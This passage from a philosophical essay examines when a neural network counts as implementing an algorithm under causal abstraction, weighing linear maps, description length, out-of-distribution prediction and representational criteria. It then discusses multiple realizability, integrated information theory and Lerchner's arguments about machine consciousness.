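Geiger and colleagues would keep both, as they were inclined to accept the second circuit for the matching task. They think the missing requirement comes from explanation, and they give three practical reasons. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know about the rest. Researchers may also want to predict how further training will change the system. And they usually have only a vague idea of what the task includes.

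Suppose a child can do the matching task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child runs the matching algorithm, they should also succeed when a pair of arrows replaces the faces, provided they can tell up from down. If they fail with arrows, B2 stood at best for sameness of faces, not for sameness in general.

This position excludes no good mappings and stays within interventionism. But if we accept it, we learn nothing new from the claim that a network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements a given algorithm. A researcher who reports such a claim as a discovery must mean something stronger.

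One option is to keep the permissive definition and claim less. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which hypotheses their tests can't tell apart. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart without a magnet. If a researcher allows every map, the tests can't distinguish the algorithm with V from its rival with W, so the evidence supports only the claim that the network fits both.

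### Allowing only linear maps

In practice, most researchers use only linear maps, such as rotations. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts). Sutter and colleagues contrast this hypothesis with the stricter idea that single units carry the information and the looser idea that any non-linear encoding is possible.

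The restriction handles both test cases correctly. It obviously keeps the rotation. To see why it rejects V, suppose we use a linear map to swap V. Afterwards, H1 is the sum of a number from the source, *f*, and a number from the base, *g*. Take one source with V = 0 and one with V = 1, and one base with y = 0 and one with y = 1. The algorithm requires:

- *f*₀ + *g*₀ > 0.5 and *f*₁ + *g*₁ > 0.5, because V equals y
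- *f*₀ + *g*₁ ≤ 0.5 and *f*₁ + *g*₀ ≤ 0.5, because V differs from y

Adding the first two inequalities shows that the total of all four numbers is more than 1, but adding the other two shows that it is at most 1, so no linear map works. The contrived map worked because it calculated the answer itself, which takes a non-linear step.

We also have reason to expect linear encoding, because a layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can read a linearly stored variable directly. Neuroscientists use a similar argument when they fit linear maps from neural recordings to computational models. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linearly encoded variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, game playing and syntax. But the methods in these studies assumed linearity, so they would have missed variables stored in other ways. Sutter and colleagues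 add that networks compute non-linear functions, so nothing guarantees in advance that they store information linearly.

The clearest exception is the "onion" representation that Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a size. To see the difficulty in a toy version, suppose a list has two symbols, each either *a* or *b*. The first symbol adds 1 to its letter's unit, and the second adds 0.1.

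| List | Unit for *a* | Unit for *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 1.1 | 0 |
| *ab* | 1 | 0.1 |
| *ba* | 0.1 | 1 |
| *bb* | 0 | 1.1 |

All four states lie on one line, so a rotation can't give each of the two positions its own direction. A non-linear map can easily separate the positions, as we do when we read the digits of a number.

Other apparent exceptions are less serious. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No single direction encodes the day, but a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle, and constructive abstraction lets us read the day from the angle. The restriction applies only to the translation, so this counts as a linear map.

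The answer can also depend on which variable we look for. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and needed a non-linear probe to recover the board from its activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues later recovered the board with a linear probe by looking for whether each piece belonged to the player about to move instead of whether it was black or white.

In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. In their 2026 paper on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some features non-linearly. Both statements can be true, because showing that we can recover information from a network is easier than showing that the network uses it. Sutter and colleagues also show that linear maps can pass spuriously, so requiring maps to be linear doesn't rule out every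 bad one.

Linearity would be far too strict as a general condition on implementation. On the computer with a cache, finding the program variable x meant checking a tag to see which cell the cached number belonged to. That isn't a linear operation, yet the computer plainly has a variable x. The restriction to linear mappings rests on an empirical hypothesis about neural networks, and interventionism gives no reason to adopt it.

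### Charging for complexity

We could penalise non-linear maps for their complexity instead of banning them. Researchers tried several versions of this with probes. John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave probes "control tasks" with random labels, because a probe's success on real labels shows little if it can also memorise random ones. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the probe's help. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never settled.

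The proposal by Voita and Titov uses the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best model of some data gives the shortest total description:

**total length = length of the model + length of the data, given the model**

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply this to explanations of networks, with the network's own behaviour as the data. They measure an explanation's complexity by its length, and its unfaithfulness by the corrections needed to recover the behaviour. The whole network is known, so there is no noise to allow for, and they instead set a required level of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that reaches it. They also require each part of the explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct the component it describes, because otherwise "a mathematical function" would be a valid description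 of anything.

We can extend the idea to the map between the network and the algorithm. The map for the shuffled lookup table that adds three digits had to list 1,000 addresses, and specifying their order takes about 8,500 bits. The table's answers run from 0 to 27, so each fits in five bits, and a plain list of them all takes 5,000 bits. The map is therefore longer than the behaviour it was supposed to help explain. For an unshuffled table, the map needs only the rule for splitting a number into digits.

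Requiring a short mapping also gives the right answer in our two test cases, since the rotation is specified by one angle and the map for V needs an entry for each of twelve mixed combinations. But some good mappings are long. The neurons that carry a variable may be scattered through a brain in no particular order, and listing them could take many bits. Length also depends on the description language. If the language named the table's addresses in their shuffled order, the shuffled table would have the short map. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior beliefs and computing power.

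The quality of an explanation can reasonably depend on that, but it would be strange if whether a chip implements an algorithm depended on the speed of its interpreter's computer. Appealing to complexity also goes beyond interventionism, since two maps can give exactly the same control and differ only in length. Complexity seems better suited to choosing among true claims of implementation than to deciding which claims are true.

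### Predicting new cases

A map that a researcher has fitted to some inputs should also work on others. This requirement doesn't rule out the map in the theorem's proof, which already works for every possible input. It only constrains maps found from a sample. Complexity matters again for those maps, because people can usually learn a simple map from fewer examples.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether variables found on familiar prompts help predict when a model will answer unfamiliar ones correctly. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks, including the ones about price ranges and about Mary and John. For each task, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate the variables of an algorithm proposed in earlier research. Then they changed something irrelevant to the task,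 such as the currency or the language of the prompt, and the model became less accurate.

Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, takes a variable's value from the new prompt and copies it into several prompts that the model already answers correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable properly, so the method predicts a correct answer to the new prompt. They compared it with the model's confidence and with a probe trained to recognise wrong answers from activations at the end of the prompt. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

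| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Mary and John, new language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Factual recall, new language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Multiple choice, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, increased length | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

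Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. The probe scored higher than counterfactual simulation on familiar price prompts, 0.96 against 0.91, but its score fell sharply when the currency changed. Confidence was slightly better on familiar multiple-choice questions. Huang and colleagues think this is because those questions cover many subjects and share little except their format, so the proposed algorithm captures only a small part of what the model does.

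This is good evidence that DAS can find something the model also relies on for prompts that weren't used to find it. It doesn't show that success on new inputs identifies the right algorithm. Huang and colleagues used only linear maps and took the algorithms as given. In the earlier networks with a known algorithm, non-linear maps for the wrong algorithm also worked on new inputs. Some variables in early layers had high interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) but were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

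The requirement needs a stated range of inputs, or it will exclude good mappings. For example, the hand-built matching network works for bits but not for all real numbers. Within that range, the requirement is entirely interventionist, because asking about a new input means asking what would happen if the input were different.

Geiger and colleagues also want good explanations to predict how a system will learn, which may be a more demanding requirement. If a map picks out states that play no part in how the network normally works, we have little reason to expect further training to preserve them. In the network with V, training could change H2 completely without affecting the output, and the map would then fail.

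### Requiring the states to represent something

The algorithm for the matching task is supposed to involve a judgement that two objects are the same, so perhaps the system needs a state that means this. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria from earlier work by Jacqueline Harding for when a state R represents a property P in a task:

1. **Information.** R carries information about P.
2. **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
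3. **Misrepresentation.** R can get P wrong.

In the matching circuit, B2 represents whether the second pair matches. It normally agrees with the facts, C depends on it, and somebody could set it to 0 when the objects are the same.

Whether the criterion of use rejects V depends on how we test for use. V passes if we set it through the contrived map, because the output changes as it should, but it fails if we look at what the network does with H2 on ordinary runs, because nothing in the network reads H2. On Geiger and colleagues' approach, a state inherits its content from the algorithm's variable that it implements, so we need a mapping before we can assign the content, and representation can't narrow down the mappings.

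A stronger requirement would need the states' representational content to come from another source. Shagrir and Mark Sprevak both hold that a system computes only if its states represent something. What the states represent could settle some ambiguous cases, such as whether a component is an AND gate or an OR gate when both readings fit. But it is hard to say what independent source would give content to the inner variables of a trained network, because people's use of the network fixes only what its inputs and outputs mean.

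Rescorla rejects the general requirement that states represent something, because it excludes ordinary machines. A vending machine can keep track of how much money it has received by moving through three states, and an elevator can follow its controller, even if none of their states represents anything. He thinks representation matters only for algorithms whose instructions mention it.

Rescorla's example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which repeatedly takes remainders. He imagines two physically identical machines, one in a society that writes numbers in base 10 and the other in a society that uses base 13. Given "115" and "20", both produce "15". In base 10 this is correct, because 115 divided by 20 leaves 15. In base 13 the same numerals mean 187 and 26, so the remainder should be 5, but "15" means 18. He concludes that only the first machine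 implements Euclid's method.

No intervention on the machines themselves could reveal this difference, so his condition goes well beyond interventionism. Someone who prefers a purely causal account can say that both machines implement the same operations on numerals, and that the societies determine whether those operations count as arithmetic. That description seems complete, though Rescorla objects that it rewrites algorithms that computer scientists normally state in terms of numbers.

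### A network that errs on one input

Any account that requires an exact match has trouble meeting the misrepresentation criterion. Suppose a network performs the matching task with 20 shapes, which gives 400 possible ordered pairs. It judges every pair correctly except a circle followed by an oval, which it treats as the same shape. We would like to say that it runs the matching algorithm and sometimes misjudges the second pair.

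But the network doesn't exactly implement that algorithm, and it does exactly implement another one, in which B2 is 1 when the shapes are the same *or* when a circle comes before an oval. Judged by this second algorithm, the network never makes a mistake. We could remove any system's errors this way, by writing them into the algorithm. Philosophers of mind have long discussed a similar difficulty about what makes a thought mistaken, called the disjunction problem.

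Approximate abstraction lets us say that the network is close to the intended algorithm, but it doesn't let us call the mismatch an error in the network. Simplicity, measured by total description length, doesn't favour either algorithm, even though the second has an arbitrary exception. Picking out one pair among 400 takes about nine bits, whether we put those bits in the algorithm or in a list of corrections. If we follow Gauderis and colleagues and fix the required faithfulness first, the result depends on the tolerance we choose. We get the intended algorithm if we tolerate one mismatch in 400, and the second if we tolerate none.

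Geiger and colleagues mention another possibility, suggested by Cameron Buckner, that the larger system treats the response as an error and tends to correct it. The intended algorithm would then be an ideal that the network moves towards. We could test this by training a copy a little further. If the exception disappears and the rest of B2 stays the same, the intended algorithm described the network better over time. If the exception remains, we could still call it an error, but the standard would then come from what the designers wanted.

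Rescorla's answer is stricter. He holds that a system doesn't literally implement an inaccurate model, though the model may still be useful, as a frictionless surface is in physics. This seems right about the present network. Saying "it runs the matching algorithm badly" implies both that the network approximates the algorithm and that the algorithm is the standard of correctness for what the network does. The network's current causal structure supports only the first claim.

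### Requiring the states to be the system's own

The problem with V may be that the observer invented it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation shows that two models agree under matching interventions, but not where the low-level model represents each variable. Constructive abstraction assigns each variable a location, but if the translation is unrestricted, that location can be almost anything. Rescorla describes proposals by Jack Copeland, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Matthias Scheutz to allow only "natural" physical states and exclude "gerrymandered" ones. It is difficult to say which states are natural without simply listing the ones we prefer.

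*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) draws the line between interpretation, which depends on people's aims and conventions, and implementation, which depends on the system's own organisation. Kanai and Ma develop this idea but use the words differently. They let "implementation" cover any mapping that preserves transitions across inputs and perturbations, and reserve "intrinsic realization" for cases where the states also belong to the system. A grouping of physical states is intrinsic if it meets five conditions:

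1. **Physical support.** Physical processes inside the system carry out the transitions between groups.
2. **Intervention tracking.** Permitted interventions change the groups and the measurements in a systematic, lawful way.
3. **Relabelling invariance.** Renaming the variables leaves the structure the same.
4. **Causal individuation.** What a group does in the system defines it, and not a meaning that somebody assigns.
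5. **Dynamical closure.** The current group, the intervention and the input together determine the next group.

These conditions exclude the rock with a labelled log, because the effects of intervening on the rock wouldn't match the labels. The map for V is harder to exclude. Physical processes connect the hidden layer to the output, renaming changes nothing, and the map ensures that V and y together determine the output. If the map's swaps count as permitted interventions, they also have lawful effects, so only the fourth condition might still exclude the map.

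We can make that condition precise by asking whether the difference between two states could ever affect the output when we override one unit at a time. In the network with V, the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1 give different values of V but the same value of H1. Whatever we do to H1 or H2, the output is the same for both inputs, so the difference in V has no effect. In the network for AND, the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0 both give "false". But if we hold H1 at 1, the first gives 0.14, which is "true", and the second gives −0.46, which is "false". The difference between these states can therefore affect the output, so the condition doesn't rule out the rotation.

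This test probably won't carry over to large networks. Few differences in their activations are completely inert, so almost any distinction would matter under some intervention. The test also depends on overriding single units, and trained networks gave us reason to doubt that single units are the right variables. If Kanai and Ma instead allow direct measurements of H2, the two inputs produce different readouts, and V's distinction counts as real again.

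Geiger and colleagues think that appealing to naturalness goes beyond interventionism, because we can already use a contrived map to answer every question about manipulation that arises from the algorithm. Kanai and Ma's conditions go less far beyond interventionism, since they rely heavily on interventions. But Kanai and Ma still need to know which interventions and measurements are the system's own, and further interventions can't determine that.

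## Does the account show that a computation, or a mind, can be made of anything?

Causal abstraction allows physically different systems to implement the same algorithm. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realizability, and the matching circuit gives an example. We have already seen a network of ReLU units that implements it. We can also build it from the NAND gates on a 7400 chip. The part that computes B1 takes five gates:

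- N1 = NAND(A1, A2)
- N2 = NAND(A1, N1)
- N3 = NAND(A2, N1)
- N4 = NAND(N2, N3), which is 1 when A1 and A2 differ
- B1 = NAND(N4, N4), which is the opposite of N4

The parts for B2 and C work the same way, so the circuit needs fifteen gates, or four chips with one gate to spare. The table shows what happens in each version when the inputs are 1, 1, 1, 0 and we set B2 to 1.

| | Matching circuit | NAND gates | ReLU units |
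|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | B2 = 0, C = 0 | Both wires at about 0.2 V | H3 = 1, H4 = 0, Y = 0.01 |
| Intervention | Hold B2 at 1 | Force B2's wire to 3.4 V | Hold H3 and H4 at 0 |
| Result | C = 1 | Output wire at about 3.4 V | Y = 0, read as C = 1 |

In general, suppose *H* is an abstraction of two low-level models, *L*₁ and *L*₂, with state maps τ₁ and τ₂. If an intervention *i* on *L*₁ and an intervention *j* on *L*₂ both translate as the high-level intervention *h*, then:

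**τ₁(Run(*L*₁ under *i*)) = Run(*H* under *h*) = τ₂(Run(*L*₂ under *j*))**

The two devices therefore agree about every intervention that we can state in terms of *H*. They can still differ in other ways:

- **Timing.** A signal may have to pass through eight NAND gates in a row. How long the network takes depends on whether a laptop or a person with a pencil does the arithmetic.
- **Energy.** The circuit's variables don't determine how much power either device uses.
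- **Failures.** The gates tolerate some electrical noise, but the network stops working if somebody rounds two of its weights to −1.
- **Interventions below the chosen level.** If we hold N1 at 1, B1 becomes 1 only when both inputs are 0. The network has no unit that corresponds to N1.

If we care about one of these, we can add it to the high-level model, but then fewer devices will share that model.

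### Coarse models are easy to share

Removing detail has the opposite effect. Without B1 and B2, the rewired circuit and a lookup table with sixteen entries also share the model. If we keep only two variables and the rule that one copies the other, a light switch and a doorbell share that model too. We therefore learn little from finding that two systems share a model unless the model is detailed.

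The same issue arises in a dispute about minds. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, distinguish the possibility that physically different systems have the same mental states from the claim that some actually do. Most analytic philosophers accept the possibility, but whether there are actual cases is controversial. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that the supposed cases look convincing because people describe mental states coarsely and brains finely. A person and an octopus can both be hungry if "hungry" means little more than being disposed to look for food, even though their brains differ neuron by neuron. Anyone who claims that two systems realise the same state should therefore specify how detailed the shared model is.

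Lawrence Shapiro doubts that every physical difference makes for a different realization. He doesn't count a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design as different realizations, because each metal contributes only its stiffness. Causal abstraction can represent this with an intermediate model of levers and a screw, which both corkscrews share. The two versions of the matching circuit differ more than the corkscrews do, because one combines bits and the other subtracts numbers.

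Even when a state can be realised in many ways, the physical details may be the best evidence of what it is. McGrath and Russin use chess as an example. People can play it with coconuts in the sand, so no physical property makes something a pawn. But someone working out the rules by watching would learn a lot from seeing that all the pieces in the front row look alike. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position because they don't know the network's algorithm in advance.

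### Do two networks run the same algorithm?

Sun and Toneva developed a way to compare two networks without first finding out what algorithm either one runs. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those models, so they create variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task. They then repeat these steps:

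1. Draw two variants of network A and one of network B.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one variant's activations into another's.
3. Check whether the two variants of A are closer to each other than one of them is to the variant of B.
4. Do the same with A and B exchanged.

If both networks run the same algorithm, variants of one network should be closer to each other only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variants are always closer to each other, the score is 0.

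Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The networks' task was to say whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for it by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers for each, with various architectures and weights. Scores were high for networks with the same algorithm. They averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the method also detected the broader similarity among the sorting algorithms.

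They then compared pretrained language models on the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models solve this task with one circuit and Pythia models with another. The scores averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This result is weaker evidence, because models from one family also share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they run.

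The method compares activations only through linear maps. If we allowed every map, we would learn little from the comparison. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that any two networks that solve a task and meet the other assumptions would then implement all the same algorithms, as long as both are large enough to do so.

If having a mind depended only on running the right algorithm, and any translation counted, then a network that met the theorem's assumptions and behaved like a person on every input would have a mind, however it worked inside. The permissive definition therefore comes close to bringing back the view that behaviour is enough for having a mind, which Block's table of conversations was supposed to refute.

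### The premise behind substrate independence

Substrate independence is the claim that a property depends only on a system's high-level organisation and not on what the system is made of. Multiple realizability doesn't establish this by itself. The full argument is:

1. Two systems share the high-level model *H*.
2. Whether a system has property *Q* depends only on *H*.
3. So either both systems have *Q* or neither does.

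Causal abstraction can support the claim that the systems share *H*, but whether *Q* depends only on *H* is a separate question, and the answer varies by property. Whether a system judges pairs correctly depends only on the matching circuit's model. Its power use also depends on how that model is implemented, so the NAND version could use less than a watt while the ReLU version didn't.

For consciousness, the best-known argument for the premise is a thought experiment from Chalmers. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. The person behaves and talks as before, and Chalmers finds it implausible that their experience could fade without their noticing. In terms of causal abstraction, the model of signals between neurons stays the same, and only the levels below it change. Whether the argument works depends on whether anything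 at those lower levels matters for experience.

### Kanai and Ma's conditional result

People often object that a simulated brain can't be conscious, just as a simulated storm can't get anything wet. Kanai and Ma reply that the word "simulation" covers different relations. In an external simulation, an observer interprets one system's states as standing for another's, as meteorologists do with a weather model. A duplicate also reproduces the relevant physical material. Kanai and Ma think consciousness requires more than external simulation but doesn't require duplication.

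Their own relation holds between a brain and another system if we can pair up their states, inputs, interventions and readouts one to one. The states must be groupings that belong to each system and not to an observer. The pairing must also meet four conditions:

- **Physical realization.** The other system must actually go through the states. A file that lists all the brain's connections doesn't.
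- **Transition preservation.** Matching states must lead to matching states under matching inputs and interventions. A film of the brain fails this condition.
- **Counterfactual preservation.** Each readout must match what its counterpart would have shown under every permitted intervention. A table that merely stores the brain's outputs fails here.
- **Boundary adequacy.** If the brain's organisation includes parts of the body or its surroundings, the other system needs counterparts for them.

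The NAND and ReLU versions of the matching circuit could stand in this relation if the permitted readouts were A1 to A4, B1, B2 and C. Adding N1 to the readouts would rule this out, because nothing in the network corresponds to N1.

Kanai and Ma write *K*(*P*) for the intrinsic causal-computational organisation of a system *P*. Their result is:

**If *Q*(*P*) = *F*(*K*(*P*)) for every system *P*, and *K*(machine) matches *K*(brain), then *Q*(machine) = *Q*(brain).**

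Here *F* is a rule that gives the same answer for matching organisations, so the conclusion follows immediately. Kanai and Ma say that the substantive claims are all in the premise and the definition of matching. The result shows that an opponent must either deny that consciousness depends only on intrinsic organisation or identify some part of that organisation that the machine lacks. It doesn't show that any computer is conscious, and someone who believes that one is must still defend the premise.

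No real machine would match a brain exactly, so Kanai and Ma add an approximate version. It assumes that small differences in organisation make only small differences to experience, and we don't know whether that is true.

### Integrated information theory and stored programs

Integrated information theorists agree with Kanai and Ma that consciousness depends on a system's own causal structure, but they look for that structure in the physical units. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure, which consists of the ways each subset of a system's units constrains the system's past and future states. The system must also be integrated, so that dividing it would reduce its causal power.

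Two small counters show why this conflicts with the definition of implementation from Geiger, Harding and Icard. Each counter has two bits and updates both at once:

- In the binary counter, the new E1 is XOR(E1, E2) and the new E2 is NOT E2.
- In the ring counter, the new F1 is F2 and the new F2 is NOT F1.

| Step | E1, E2 | F1, F2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
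| 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The binary counter and the ring counter both cycle through four states. In the ring counter, each bit affects the other, but in the binary counter, E1 never affects E2, so the binary counter isn't integrated. Integrated information theory therefore treats the two differently. Yet each is a one-to-one redescription of the other, with F1 = E1 and F2 = XOR(E1, E2). If the definition of implementation permits this translation, the counters implement all the same algorithms, and the difference in integration is lost.

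*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives a larger example of the same kind. Its three systems all count eight coins and have the same transitions between states of the whole system, but their cause-effect structures differ.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to computers. They compared pairs of systems built from units that are either on or off. In each pair, a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory, perfectly simulated the other system. According to the theory, the two systems had different cause-effect structures, whatever function the computer simulated. Findlay and colleagues conclude that, if the theory is right, a computer could reproduce all our behaviour, perhaps even by simulating our neurons, without having our experiences.

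Suppose such a computer simulates the ring counter, storing F1 and F2 in two memory cells. Neither cell acts directly on the other, because the processor reads from one and writes to the other over many ticks. If we look at the cells only after each complete update, they follow the ring counter's rules, and changing a cell between updates has the effect those rules predict. So the ring counter is a causal abstraction of the computer.

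An integrated information theorist can accept this. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, only the most strongly integrated of any overlapping sets of units can be conscious, so it makes no difference whether the computer also has a good description in terms of F1 and F2. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch argue similarly in *Consciousness* (2015) that a computer's physical parts have real causal powers, but that a simulated brain has no more of a brain's causal power than a simulated star has of a star's gravity.

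On this view, a ring counter made of silicon gates has the same cause-effect structure as one made of neurons that follow the same rules, so silicon isn't the obstacle. But according to the theory, a program can't give the computer that structure.

Kanai and Ma reply that treating the hardware elements as the units is itself an outsider's choice, since the system's own units might be combinations of those elements. This needs some qualification, because the theory doesn't always use the smallest elements. Albantakis (2025) points out in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that its proponents have worked out how several elements can form one larger unit. Kanai and Ma also don't assume exclusion, so a simulation could be conscious at the level of F1 and F2 whatever is true of the hardware. The disagreement is therefore about which combinations are allowed and whether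 only one level can count.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticises the theory using versions of the gradual-replacement thought experiment. Suppose a single computer takes over the work of the chips that replaced somebody's neurons, one chip at a time. The person still reports a vivid experience, but according to the theory, the experience has disappeared or changed completely by the end. That is hard to believe, although a theorist who already thinks that experience can change or disappear while behaviour stays the same has no reason to be surprised.

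### Lerchner's mapmaker

Kanai and Ma and the integrated information theorists both assume that a system has its causal organisation whether or not anybody interprets it. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, denies that this is true of computation. Lerchner, who works at Google DeepMind, argues as follows:

1. Physical quantities such as voltages vary continuously.
2. A computation needs a finite set of symbols, so somebody must decide which physical states count as which symbol.
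3. Only an agent that already has experiences and concepts can do this. Lerchner calls this agent the mapmaker.
4. Computation therefore presupposes consciousness and can't produce it.

Lerchner accepts that a transistor can settle at a stable voltage by itself, but thinks treating the voltage as a symbol is a further step. For example, a change from 2.0 V to 2.1 V is a real physical event that makes no difference to the computation. Lerchner concludes that the computation's causal dynamics depend on the mapmaker's rules and not on the physics.

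The 7400 is a counterexample to that conclusion. Because of the chip's physics, the next gate responds the same way to 2.0 V and 2.1 V. The same physics ruled out a threshold of 3 V. Although people choose to call the higher range "1", they don't choose how the ranges affect one another. Causal abstraction can settle this part of the dispute because it tests whether a proposed grouping predicts what the chip does under interventions.

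One of Lerchner's examples is a voltage trace that somebody could read as Beethoven's Fifth or as a list of stock prices, with nothing in the physics to favour either reading. In a related reply, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* argues that such cases don't show that computation presupposes consciousness without a further premise.

The claim that only a conscious agent could be a mapmaker is also open to question. A LessWrong post, *computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, suggests that the mapmaker is a process in the brain, which other software might carry out. It also quotes Alex Bogdan's objection that Lerchner risks "deciding the issue by definition" when he assumes that having real concepts requires experience. Lerchner's reason for the assumption is that an algorithm that sorts data into clusters finds only a statistical centre, which isn't the concept of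 red unless it is based on some experience of red. A functionalist would deny that the concept requires such experience.

Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts. But a neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner answers that an organism's experiences are physically made of its metabolic and thermodynamic processes, and so share their causal power. A functionalist can likewise say that experiences are made of a chip's organisation and share its causal power. Causal abstraction gives no way to decide between these claims, because they are about what an experience is made of.

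The same is true of Lerchner's observation that a simulation of photosynthesis produces no glucose. But a simulated calculator gives real answers to sums. The premise that consciousness depends only on high-level organisation is true if consciousness is like addition and false if it is like glucose.

*From Maps to Metabolism* agrees with Lerchner and adds that physical facts alone don't settle where a system's boundaries are. The boundary objection is harder to answer. Engineers can choose whether to count a chip's power supply as part of the system, but whether somebody is in pain can't depend on such a choice. A theory that bases consciousness on computation therefore needs a way to find the boundary. Causal abstraction doesn't supply one, because it starts from a low-level model that somebody has already chosen.

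### Which level matters for consciousness?

These positions differ over what two systems must have in common in order to have the same experience.

| Position | What the systems must share | Is running the right program enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is enough | The same output for every input | Yes, if it produces the right behaviour |
| Kanai and Ma's premise | Intrinsic causal-computational organisation | Only if the machine realises that organisation |
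| Integrated information theory | The cause-effect structure of the most integrated set of units | No |
| Lerchner | The physical constitution that experience requires | No |

Once we fix a level of description and the permitted maps, we can use causal abstraction to determine whether two systems share a model at that level, but not which row of the table is right.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, also see the debate about AI consciousness as largely a dispute over levels. They distinguish five levels: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the living organism, and the organism together with its environment. Their statistical model combines a person's confidence that each level is the one that matters with evidence about whether a system has the right features at that level. For current language models, the resulting probability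 of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending as much on the choice of level as on the reading of the evidence. Chandaria and colleagues warn that these figures only illustrate how much the result depends on the assumptions.

Albantakis argues that we should choose between theories by how well they explain human consciousness, where we have the most evidence. For example, integrated information theorists say they can explain why the cerebellum contributes nothing to experience although it has more neurons than the cortex. They also predict that silent neurons can contribute to an experience, provided they can still respond. Kanai and Ma seem committed to denying this, because they exclude parts that are idle during the actual run. Albantakis says researchers were testing the prediction in 2025. But anyone who accepts the unfolding argument will doubt that an experiment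 based on people's reports could decide between the theories.
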